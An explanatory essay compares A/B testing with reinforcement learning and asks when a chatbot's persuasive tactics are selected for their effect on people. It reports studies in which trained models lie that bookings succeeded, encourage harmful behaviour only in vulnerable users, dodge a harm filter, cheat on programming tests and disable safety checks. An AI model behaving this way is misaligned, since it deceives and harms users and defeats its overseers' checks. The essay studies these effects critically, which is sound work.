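Some companies have too few users to test every idea on, so they test most ideas on other people. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* reports that Google ran 654,680 experiments on its search engine in 2018. Only 15,096 of these, or about 2%, used live traffic. Most of the rest were search quality tests and side-by-side comparisons, which Google ran with trained raters.

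### How many customers a test needs

Users run short because small effects are hard to distinguish from luck. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the current rate and d is the smallest change that the company wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded value that gives a test an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise in retention from 6% to 7%, the subscription firm needs

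n = 16 × 0.06 × 0.94/0.01² ≈ 9,000

customers per group. For a rise from 6% to 6.3%, it needs

n = 16 × 0.06 × 0.94/0.003² ≈ 100,000

The second change is less than a third as large, and because the formula squares d, detecting it takes about eleven times as many people.

If 1,400 customers a day open the cancellation page, the firm can detect the larger change in about two weeks, but the smaller one would take nearly five months. Running two-week tests one after another, it could complete 26 a year, of which about three would win at Spotify's success rate. At that pace, testing all 65,536 pages would take about 2,500 years.

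A large company has many more visitors than a small firm, so it can detect small effects and build a page from hundreds of slight improvements. A small firm has to look for changes with large effects. This could push it towards cruder tactics, since the effect of an alarming countdown may be easier to detect in a small test than the effect of a clearer sentence.

### How many replies a training run uses

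Reinforcement learning involves many more rounds. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 256,000 replies to its 31,000 prompts, in 500 batches of 512. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a 2025 model for mathematics, coding and similar problems, on about 5.3 million replies, in 10,400 steps of 512.

A reward model scored InstructGPT's replies and automatic checks scored R1-Zero's, so neither run needed customers. If a firm uses real customers' decisions as the reward, it has to wait for customers, as it does when it tests a page. With 1,400 chats a day, the subscription firm would fill about 500 batches of 1,000 chats in a year.

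At that rate, the model in the single-weight example would need more than five years to get through the 2,700 batches that made nine in ten of its replies urgent. The A/B test took two weeks and 20,000 customers, after which every customer saw the timer. A step size ten times larger would shorten the training to about 200 days but make it more erratic. So training on real customers can be slower than A/B testing when a single tactic has an effect this small.

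### What a test and a chat reveal

Information theory uses bits to measure how much we learn from an outcome. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely. If 12% of tests win, learning whether a test won provides about half a bit. If 6% of customers stay, learning whether a customer stayed provides about a third of a bit, so 20,000 chats would seem to provide more than 6,000 bits.

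Nearly all of that comes from differences between customers that are unrelated to the tactic, and the 20,000 visits in an A/B test contain just as much of this noise.

But if the chatbot seldom uses a tactic, a chat provides less information about it than a visit in an A/B test does. In the test, the firm shows the timer to half of its customers, which is close to the best split for comparing two versions. If 10% of chats are urgent, the firm needs about 2.8 times as many chats as it would with an even split to estimate the effect of urgency equally well. If 1% are, it needs about 25 times as many. Training can therefore go through thousands of chats without making a rare tactic much more or less common.

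But the same chats provide evidence about every feature that varies between replies. One customer's decision is evidence about the urgent line, the apology, the explanation of prices and the length of the reply, and the update adjusts all of these tendencies at once. A test of the timer doesn't show whether the page should apologise. Adjusting many tendencies together is a large part of what makes gradient descent practical for a model with billions of weights.

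The two processes also differ in what happens after a failure. When a variant loses an A/B test, the live page stays the same, but the people who ran the test may learn something that affects which variants they write next. Spotify counts about 64% of its experiments as informative, including those that detect harm and those large enough to rule out the improvement the team hoped for. In training, a reply with below-average reward changes the weights directly, making the chatbot a little less likely to write anything similar, without any engineer having to interpret the failure or even notice it.

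### Bandits and evolving pages

Some systems for improving web pages fall between an A/B test and a training run. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named for a gambler choosing among several slot machines. Each machine corresponds to a version of the page. The system sends more visitors to the versions that seem to be doing well, instead of dividing them evenly until the end.

In one such method, Thompson sampling, the system keeps a range of plausible retention rates for each page. For each new customer, it draws one rate at random from each range and shows the page with the highest draw. Suppose 60 of the first 1,000 customers shown the plain page stay, and 70 of the first 1,000 shown the timer page stay. An ordinary test wouldn't count this difference as significant. Thompson sampling would give the timer page roughly an 82% chance of being better and show it to about that share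 of the next customers. If the timer page's lead was luck, later results would probably reduce its share.

A bandit therefore acts on weak evidence and adjusts gradually, as training does. But it can't write a new page or change the ones designers made.

Ascend, a commercial system from Sentient Technologies, also produces new combinations. Designers list the elements of a page and the options for each. The system starts with pages that differ from the current one in a single element and shows each to about 2,000 visitors. It keeps the better-performing half, then makes new pages by mixing the options of successful ones and occasionally changing an option at random.

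Miikkulainen and colleagues describe a trial on a site that directs people to online education programmes. Designers supplied nine elements with two to nine options each, making 381,024 possible pages. Over 60 days in 2016, Ascend tried 111 of them, or about 0.03%, on 599,008 visits. The share of visitors who took the desired action was 5.61% for the existing page and an estimated 8.22% for the best new one. In a separate A/B test, the new page did 43.5% better than the old one.

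The best pages combined a bright background with a white button, black text and a more active invitation to click. The designers had written every option but hadn't planned this combination, and they called Ascend "the ugly widget generator". Miikkulainen and colleagues say the combination created a sense of urgency that the original page lacked. It isn't clear that this urgency was manipulative, since a vivid button may simply be easier to find.

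With 2,000 visits per page, Ascend could reliably detect only differences of about two percentage points or more. Miikkulainen and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent winner is therefore often a page that got lucky. To address this, they tried adding three bandit methods in simulation. Two of them, including Thompson sampling, raised both the best page's rate and the overall rate by 5–10% compared with dividing visitors evenly.

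Designers' habits limit such systems more than the mathematics does. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) reports that designers who are used to A/B testing often offer as few elements and options as possible. They also tend to adopt the first significant improvement instead of letting the search continue. Both habits keep the result closer to what a person had in mind.

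### Small hills

Like a walker going uphill in fog, in the earlier comparison, a firm can miss a better page that it already has the parts for. If a page has eight elements with four options each, 24 other pages differ from it in only one element. If none of the 24 does better, a firm that changes one element at a time has reached a local maximum, even if changing several at once would produce a much better page.

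Suppose the plain cancellation page keeps 6% of customers. Asking customers why they are leaving irritates some of them and lowers retention to 5.5%. Offering to pause the subscription also lowers it to 5.5%, perhaps because the offer looks like an obstacle. But a page that asks for the reason and then offers a pause to people who are short of time keeps 8%. A firm that tests the two changes separately will reject both. It may then adopt the countdown timer, which keeps 7% on its own, and never find the more honest page.

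Testing pairs of changes would find it, but each page has 252 possible versions that differ from it in two elements. At 26 tests a year, the firm would need nearly ten years to try them all. A system like Ascend has a better chance, because it can keep a page with one unhelpful change for a while and later combine that change with another.

Gradient descent can get stuck in the same place. Let a be the share of replies in which the chatbot asks for a reason and b the share in which it offers a pause, and suppose that it decides on each independently. The expected retention, in percent, is then

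6 − 0.5a − 0.5b + 3ab

This rises with a only if 3b is greater than 0.5, meaning that the chatbot already offers a pause in more than one reply out of six. The same holds with a and b swapped. If both habits start below one in six, training makes them rarer, and if both start above it, training makes them more common until the chatbot nearly always uses them together. The outcome therefore depends on the chatbot's habits from pretraining, even though every chat offers the same reward.

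Unlike this simple model, a real chatbot doesn't have to choose the question and the offer independently. If its training text contained conversations in which one followed the other, it will often produce them together, and training can reward the pair directly.

Having more dimensions also makes a search less likely to get stuck. *Four pitfalls of hill climbing* (Said, 2016) defends A/B testing by arguing that a product that can't be improved in one respect can usually still be improved in many others. The argument should be stronger for a model with billions of weights, because the model is at a local maximum only if no small change to the weights raises the reward. In practice, a chatbot is perhaps more likely to stop improving because it tries too few tactics. Once it almost always uses one tactic, its chats contain little evidence that another would do better.

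### Does trying more tactics change their function?

A tactic's selected-effects function depends on why the tactic was kept, not on how many candidates it beat or where it came from. The timer beat one rival, and it would have the same function if it had beaten a thousand. A tactic can come from a designer, a random mutation or a habit from pretraining without any difference to its function.

The more candidates a firm tries, the more likely it is to come across a manipulative tactic that nobody planned. Suppose one reply in 10,000 uses a form of pressure that none of the firm's designers would have thought of. There is about a 0.3% chance that it would appear at least once among 26 variants from the same source. In a year's 511,000 chats, it would appear about 50 times. People who write 26 variants also read each one, but few firms could have staff read half a million transcripts.

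The tactic may not spread even if it appears 50 times. If it keeps 12% of customers and ordinary replies keep 6%, those 50 chats retain about six customers instead of three, and luck could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. An unplanned tactic therefore becomes a real risk when the model already uses it fairly often or when a run includes very many replies. The studies of web pages suggest that false claims of shortage and warnings of loss are already fairly common.

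Repetition also affects how sure anyone can be that a tactic has a function. Suppose 12% of a firm's tests win, its tests detect 80% of real improvements, and its other variants make no difference. About 2.5% of the useless variants would win a significant result by chance, so about one winner in six would have won by luck. Such a variant stays live, but not because of anything it does to customers, so it has no selected-effects function. Chance also affects how a chatbot's weights change in each batch. But if urgency rises steadily over thousands of batches, in several runs that start from the same model, luck is unlikely to explain it.

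With more rounds of testing, a tactic's effect on customers can explain more of its features. The designer's timer was complete before it was tested, so the test explains why the firm kept it but not why it has red digits and a line about losing one's playlists. Suppose the firm had instead added the digits and the line in separate tests, keeping each because it retained more customers. The effect on customers would then explain why each part is there. It would also help explain why anyone tried the line, since nobody would have written one to go under a timer that had failed its test. A chatbot could build up a tactic in the same way, first hurrying customers, then mentioning what they would lose, then saving that warning for those who hesitate. No employee would have designed any of it, and its effect on earlier customers would explain most of how it works.

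## Does the feedback depend on an effect on people?

If a tactic's effect on customers never influenced a chatbot's training, that effect can't help explain why the chatbot uses the tactic. In a live A/B test, the effect on users always influences the result, because the test counts what users did. Training, by contrast, often involves no users. Developers may score a model on how well it predicts existing text, whether raters approve of its replies, how simulated users react, or what real people go on to believe or do. An urgent sales line can become common under any of these signals, but for different reasons.

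A rough test of the explanation condition is whether the chatbot would use the tactic less if the tactic had never influenced anyone.

### What a live test measures

Companies seldom publish their tests of pressure tactics. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) suspect that firms have run many such tests and kept the results secret, so they ran one themselves for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them.

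In the experiment, 1,963 American adults took an online survey about privacy. At the end, the researchers falsely claimed to have enrolled everyone in an identity-theft protection plan that was free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. A control group could accept or decline on one screen. A second group got mild dark patterns. The accept button was preselected and marked "recommended", and people who wanted to decline had to choose "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" and then give a reason. A third group also had to get through up to three screens about the dangers of identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and a question where clicking "No, cancel" accepted the plan.

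In the control group, 11.3% accepted. People who saw the mild patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled, and those who saw the aggressive ones almost four times as likely.

No company adopted a design because of the experiment, so it shows only which design a company's own test would have favoured. A firm that looked only at enrolment would have picked the aggressive version, and later customers would have seen countdowns because countdowns had kept earlier people enrolled. This would meet the explanation condition even for people who misread the "cancel" button and were never persuaded of anything, since the firm would still have chosen the design because of its effect on people like them.

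### Matching existing text

In pretraining, a model's score rises when it gives more probability to the token that came next in the text, and readers' reactions to the text don't affect the score. If the text is a sales page stating that only two pairs of shoes are left, the model learns to continue similar pages that way, however many pairs the page sold.

Readers' reactions may have affected what was on the page, though. Shops keep claims of scarcity partly because the claims increase sales, and designers copy them from sites that seem successful. If such claims had never persuaded shoppers, the web would probably contain fewer of them and the model would make them less often. A habit that a model learned by imitation can therefore meet the explanation condition if the tactic's effect on people influenced those who wrote the text, even though the model's own effect on people plays no part.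 The connection is weak, because the web is also full of tactics that nobody tested and that may not work, and pretraining copies those just as readily.

The same training formula can depend on people much more directly if someone chooses the training text for its effects on them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with AI models that tried to change their minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Each update rewarded only resemblance to the text, but the researchers had chosen those conversations because they changed people's minds.

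To tell whether an effect on people explains what a model learned, one therefore has to know both the formula and how developers chose the text. In this case the choice made little difference to persuasion, which rose by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points.

### Raters' approval

A rater may prefer a reply because of the effect it had on them. If a reply wins because its compliment put the rater in a good mood, training makes compliments more common. But a rater may also check a reply against a guideline, or judge that a sales letter is well made without wanting to buy anything. Training then favours the letter because it looks persuasive to someone with nothing at stake.

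Suppose raters read transcripts of the subscription firm's chats and prefer a reassuring tone. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot more reassuring. If the new tone also keeps hesitant customers from leaving, that effect is a by-product of training the chatbot to appeal to raters.

Approval depends on persuasion most clearly when raters can't easily check an answer, because a reply that convinces the rater it is correct earns the same reward as one that is correct. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that preference training could lead models to mislead raters on factual and coding questions. In such cases, the tactic worked on the raters themselves, so the explanation condition holds.

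Williams and colleagues also describe earlier research on sycophancy by Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues in 2023, which showed that models tend to confirm users' beliefs and gave some evidence that preference training contributes. Later evidence on the role of preference training is mixed. Most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured was already there after instruction tuning, which is a form of text matching, so raters' liking for agreement can't directly explain it. But OpenAI partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings for the flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

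Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually than users, who reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will grade it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a model can use that information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, training made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

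In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model learned to do so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond this way, and gave those users background details implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It still learned to target these users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist, but it doesn't show how many real people are like this, because Williams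 and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond.

An A/B test of a single page would be less likely to favour such a tactic. Suppose an appeal to loneliness raises retention by 30 percentage points among the 2% of customers who are most isolated and lowers it by one point among everybody else. On a page that all customers see, the average changes by

0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.38 points

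and the appeal loses. A chatbot that recognises isolated customers can use it only with them and gain 0.6 points. A firm can also test different pages on different groups of customers, but somebody has to define the groups first.

When simulated users provide the reward, a tactic spreads because it worked on a program. But language models learned how people react from text that people wrote, so if a simulated customer gives in to a guilt trip because real customers do, real people's reactions indirectly help explain why the tactic spread. In the same way, facts about real locks help explain the technique of a burglar who practises on a training lock built to behave like a real one. If the simulator gives in to something that no person would, people's reactions don't explain the tactic, and any influence it later has on people is accidental.

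Whether the explanation condition holds therefore depends partly on how good the simulator is. In one of the few direct checks, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose between two messages. One method trained the models to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

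The simulated audience preferred sales pitches from the Llama model trained with comments over those from its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons. El and Zou then showed real people pairs of pitches, one from each version. In 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The simulated audience's overall preference was evidently close to that of real people for these pitches, although the real people only stated a preference and bought nothing.

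The paper is better known for its claim that competition makes models dishonest, but its results support that claim less strongly than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different models. The 6.3% comes from the Llama model trained only on winning pitches, which won 56.3% of its comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% in that model. The 14.0% comes from the model trained with comments, where the share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

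The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though training made its posts more popular too. Misrepresentation or disinformation increased in five of the six combinations of model and task that El and Zou tested, so the pattern is probably real. But the results don't show whether the audience rewarded the false claims themselves or a livelier style that came with them.

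### Clicks and changed minds

Feedback can also come from large numbers of real people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text in the company's advertising tool. Advertisers had often run several human-written texts with the same picture and targeting. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the text in each pair with the higher click rate. They then used the reward model's scores to train AdLlama by reinforcement learning.

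For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. Advertisers given AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1%; p = 0.03). Both models started from the same version of Llama 2, so the difference is an estimate of what feedback about people's behaviour adds to imitation.

AdLlama's own ads received no clicks during its training; its reward model generalised from people's clicks on earlier ads by human writers. This meets the explanation condition, which allows the effect to have occurred in people relevantly like the target, but only for features that led people to click. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to exclamation marks, AdLlama will use more of them, but not because of how readers behaved. A text may also have had more clicks because Facebook happened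 to show it to readers who were more likely to click.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's beliefs rather than clicks. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each person's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points. The smallest Llama's average effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. The gain was smaller in commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

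Gradient descent changed the weights of the reward model but not those of the model that wrote the replies. The reward model picked each reply for its expected effect on one listener. The reply resembles the swindler's improvised lie, except that the prediction was based on what had changed the minds of thousands of earlier people. It meets the explanation condition even though the model that wrote it acquired no new disposition.

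An effect on people can also shape a model's behavior through its prompt. The 2025 experiments compared eight sets of instructions for persuading someone. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 2.29 points further than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then gave this strategy to commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without further training. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The models packed their messages with facts partly because a similar prompt had worked best in what amounts to an A/B test.

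### Effects that look the same in the score

A signal can depend entirely on real people without showing whether the influence on them is manipulative. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 customers who are about to leave stay after a plain reply. A clear description of a cheaper plan keeps another 20, who didn't know about it. A false deadline also keeps another 20, who are afraid of missing out. Both tactics have a retention rate of 8%, so an A/B test between them would tend to show no difference. If the chatbot uses them equally often, training will on average make both more probable at the same rate.

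Clicks and approval both show that a person responded, but not why. Someone may click on an advertisement because it describes what they were looking for or because it frightened them. Measuring belief directly has the same problem, since either a good argument or a misleading one can change a belief.

The 2026 experiments show how hard the two are to separate, even with full transcripts. The commercial models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited them to the speed and message length of a human debater, they made about 12 and lost their advantage. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about. Or people may treat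 the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two could be ordinary informing, while the last would exploit a mental shortcut, and the data aren't enough to distinguish them.

People were also poor at judging the accuracy of what they heard. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. A firm that asked customers whether a chat was honest and informative would therefore learn little about whether it was.

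A false claim may also persuade people for reasons other than its falsehood. In the 2025 study, choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that this drop was a by-product. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. Choosing replies for their effect on opinion seems to have favoured replies with more claims, some of which were wrong, so that in Sober's terms there was selection *for* making many claims and selection *of* false ones.

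The size of an effect is no better guide. Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that the law should prohibit any dark pattern that more than doubles the rate of acceptance compared with a neutral design. If the neutral rate is p₀ and the rate with the pattern is p₁, the share of acceptances that the pattern caused is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁

provided that it puts off nobody who would otherwise have accepted. This exceeds a half exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀, so each person who accepted probably wouldn't have done so on a neutral screen. But a good explanation of an unfamiliar product could also more than double its sales. The rule works only because it applies to designs that already count as dark patterns for some other reason. It would also miss the subscription firm's timer, which raises retention only from 6% to 7%.

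Waiting longer before measuring helps somewhat. After three months, perhaps 18 of the 20 customers who stayed for the cheaper plan are still there, and 6 of the 20 who stayed because of the false deadline. If the 60 others all remain, retention is 7.8% for the honest reply and 6.6% for the dishonest one. A reward based on three-month retention would favour honesty, but only because the frightened customers found out the deadline was false or calmed down. It would also arrive three months late, when the chatbot may have been through many more rounds of training.

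Effects can also fade with time even when nothing was wrong with them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers had. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but donors may have forgotten a good argument.

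### Adding honesty to the reward

Developers can try to make the score better reflect honesty by also rewarding accuracy. Meta didn't do this when it trained AdLlama. The reward was the predicted click score minus penalties for length and for drifting too far from the model that imitated curated ads. The drift penalty may have preserved some of the restraint of those ads, but it would have discouraged a move towards greater honesty just as much. El and Zou instructed their models to stay truthful, but an instruction is weaker than a reward because training still reinforces an untruthful reply if it persuades the audience.

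Suppose the subscription firm has a second model check each reply for false statements and uses the reward

reward = (1 if the customer stays, otherwise 0) − 0.05 × (1 if the checker finds a false statement, otherwise 0)

If the checker catches 90% of false deadlines and never flags a true statement, four tactics compare as follows.

| Tactic | Customers who stay | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| False deadline | 12% | 0.075 |
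| Appeal to guilt, with no false statements | 9% | 0.090 |
| Clear explanation of the options | 8% | 0.080 |
| Plain reply | 6% | 0.060 |

The penalty moves the false deadline from the best tactic to third. But the chatbot will learn to make customers feel guilty, since it can do that without saying anything false.

In Klenk's view, indifference to people's reasons is what makes an influence manipulative, and the penalty only partly removes that indifference. It explains why the chatbot stops inventing deadlines, so the chatbot is no longer indifferent to truth. But the chatbot still chooses between a guilt trip and an explanation only by how many customers each one keeps.

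The firm would do better to reward understanding. It could ask customers a few factual questions after the chat, such as what they will pay and when they can next cancel, and add a bonus for correct answers. Suppose customers get 90% of the answers right after a clear explanation and 50% after an appeal to guilt. The explanation then has the higher reward if the weight on the answers, m, satisfies

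0.08 + 0.9m > 0.09 + 0.5m

so m has to be more than 0.025. The questions need right answers, because asking customers whether they feel well informed would run into the problem that false claims feel as informative as true ones. With such a reward, what customers understand really does help explain why the chatbot explains things. The charge of indifference then fails for that choice, though it could return if the chatbot learned to cover only the points on the quiz.

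The chatbot's explanations became common because customers understood them, whatever the managers' reasons for rewarding that. If the firm added the bonus only to avoid lawsuits, it may be indifferent to whether customers understand, like the politician who gives sound arguments just to win votes. But if we judge influence by its function, the chatbot is still not indifferent in this respect.

Such terms might not make the chatbot much less persuasive. The Llama models that imitated successful conversations were no less persuasive, even though their claims were more accurate by 4.89 percentage points. If people are persuaded mostly by the number of claims, a persuader can replace false claims with true ones, at least on topics where enough true ones are available. The harder problem is that a checker can penalise only the dishonesty it recognises. The chatbot might come across a vaguer line,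 such as "offers like this don't usually last", that keeps as many customers as the false deadline but that the checker flags only 10% of the time. Its average reward would be 0.115, higher than any in the table.

Something similar happened in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. Before each round of training, they removed the conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter did reduce harmful behaviour in some of the other settings.

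### Measures that can block a winner

In A/B testing, by contrast, a company usually watches for side effects by tracking several secondary metrics, such as complaints or page speed, and can reject a variant that wins on the main metric but does badly on one of the others. Spotify, for example, rolls back experiments that harm another metric.

The main difference from a reward term is that a large enough gain in retention can outweigh the term, whereas no gain makes up for exceeding a fixed limit on a secondary metric. With a weight of 0.025 on understanding, a guilt trip that kept 15% of customers would easily score higher than the clear explanation, and the firm would have to raise the weight above 0.175 to prevent this. If the firm instead drops any page that clearly increases complaints, it does so whether the page keeps 1% more customers or 10% more.

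However, the firm has to notice the increase. Suppose a new page makes 11% of the most vulnerable customers complain instead of 1%, but these customers are only 2% of the total. Overall complaints rise from 1% to 1.2%. With 10,000 customers on each page, the expected z-score is about 1.4, so the test would miss the harm nearly three times in four. A checker that reads every reply doesn't have to rely on averages, so it can penalise a tactic used with 2% of customers as heavily as one used with everybody.

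General tests of a model's behaviour have the same dilution problem. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the model that targeted 2% of its users, and it scored no differently than before training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved models' scores on such benchmarks but did little to stop them from encouraging harmful behaviour.

Luguri and Strahilevitz included measures of this kind in their experiment, asking participants about their mood, whether they would take part in further research, and how free they had felt to refuse the plan. The aggressive dark patterns produced a strong backlash, but the mild ones did not. *Lior Strahilevitz's Research on Dark Patterns Featured*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that in the published version, which covers several experiments, many of the tactics didn't make people noticeably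 angry. A firm that tracked its customers' mood would therefore reject the countdowns and the trick question but keep the preselected button and the shaming, which still more than doubled enrolment. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns than well-educated ones.

A secondary metric that responds only to annoyance can thus make the surviving tactics harder to notice, much as the filter in the booking experiment replaced a lie with a nudge. If a firm with this metric discards every design that annoys customers and keeps one that pressures them quietly, that design survives partly because people don't notice the pressure.

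## Do trained dispositions carry over to new situations?

A countdown timer that wins an A/B test on the subscription firm's cancellation page affects nobody elsewhere until someone copies it. Training the chatbot in cancellation chats, however, adjusts the same weights that produce its replies about billing and its replies at any other organisation that licenses it from the firm. Some of those replies may use tactics that the chatbot never tried in training.

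### Copying a winning page

Suppose a gym copies the timer onto its own cancellation page. The gym's timer is there because earlier timers kept customers, so that is its function from the first day, although it may not work at the gym. In the same way, a newborn zebra's stripes have the function of deterring flies before any fly has come near.

An A/B test estimates an average effect on the people who took part. Suppose the timer works only on undecided customers and keeps an extra 5 in every 100 of them. If a fifth of those who open the firm's page are undecided, retention rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point, as in the firm's test. At the gym, most people who cancel have moved house or hurt themselves, and only one in 25 is undecided. The timer then adds 0.2 points. If it also irritates the others enough to lower their retention by half a point, the overall effect is

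0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 0.5 = −0.28 points

and the gym would do better without it.

The gym could try to predict this by weighting the firm's results for each type of customer by that type's share of the gym's own members. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) points out that such corrections rely on characteristics that analysts specify in advance, and that these go out of date if the population changes during the test. The gym also can't use weighting to predict how injured members will react if the firm's test included nobody like them.

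A result may not hold even on the page the firm tested. Online tests usually enrol people as they visit, so the sample depends on when the test runs and for how long. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day and half of whom have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. If a change wins over 3 in 100 daily visitors and none of the others, the test will show a gain of 2 points, but the true gain across all users is 1.5. Doubling the length of a test only halves this bias. People may also react to a change because it is new, and weekday visitors may differ from weekend ones.

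### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an example discovered by Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

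Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted replies that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on any of the wrong-advice sets gave such replies, while models trained on the matching correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

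The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which is closer to how the subscription firm trained its chatbot. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for inaccurate replies in a single area. The model learned only from the reward, with no bad replies to imitate, but it still became misaligned well beyond that area. It even recommended crimes, which the grader had never rewarded.

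Misalignment from narrow training shows up in only some of a model's replies in other areas. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with 168 questions from other areas and eight replies to each. The models gave misaligned replies 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied between questions. A model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its reply would be afterwards.

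Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining, some of whom are villains or give sarcastic bad advice. Training on wrong car advice strengthens these characters because they make such advice more probable, and they also say other harmful things. The evidence comes from steering, in which Wang and colleagues added or subtracted a pattern of activations that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it in the trained models suppressed their misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) mentions a more benign example of the same kind of generalisation, in which models trained on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they lived in it.

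These experiments mostly used bad data that researchers had created deliberately. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as poor answers to maths questions, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned, excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent. When they mixed good and bad synthetic data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. The misalignment was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code restored the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice nearly did.

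A commercial developer is more likely to cause such effects through reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* lists a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues among those in which narrow training of this kind led to generally misaligned models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more limited effects. They tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks, and a GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating. Both models scored 0% on the 44 questions, but they became more likely to give confident answers that they had no means of working out, and to disable safety checks that got in the way of a goal. So the cheating spread to other kinds of dishonesty and sabotage without making the models openly malicious.

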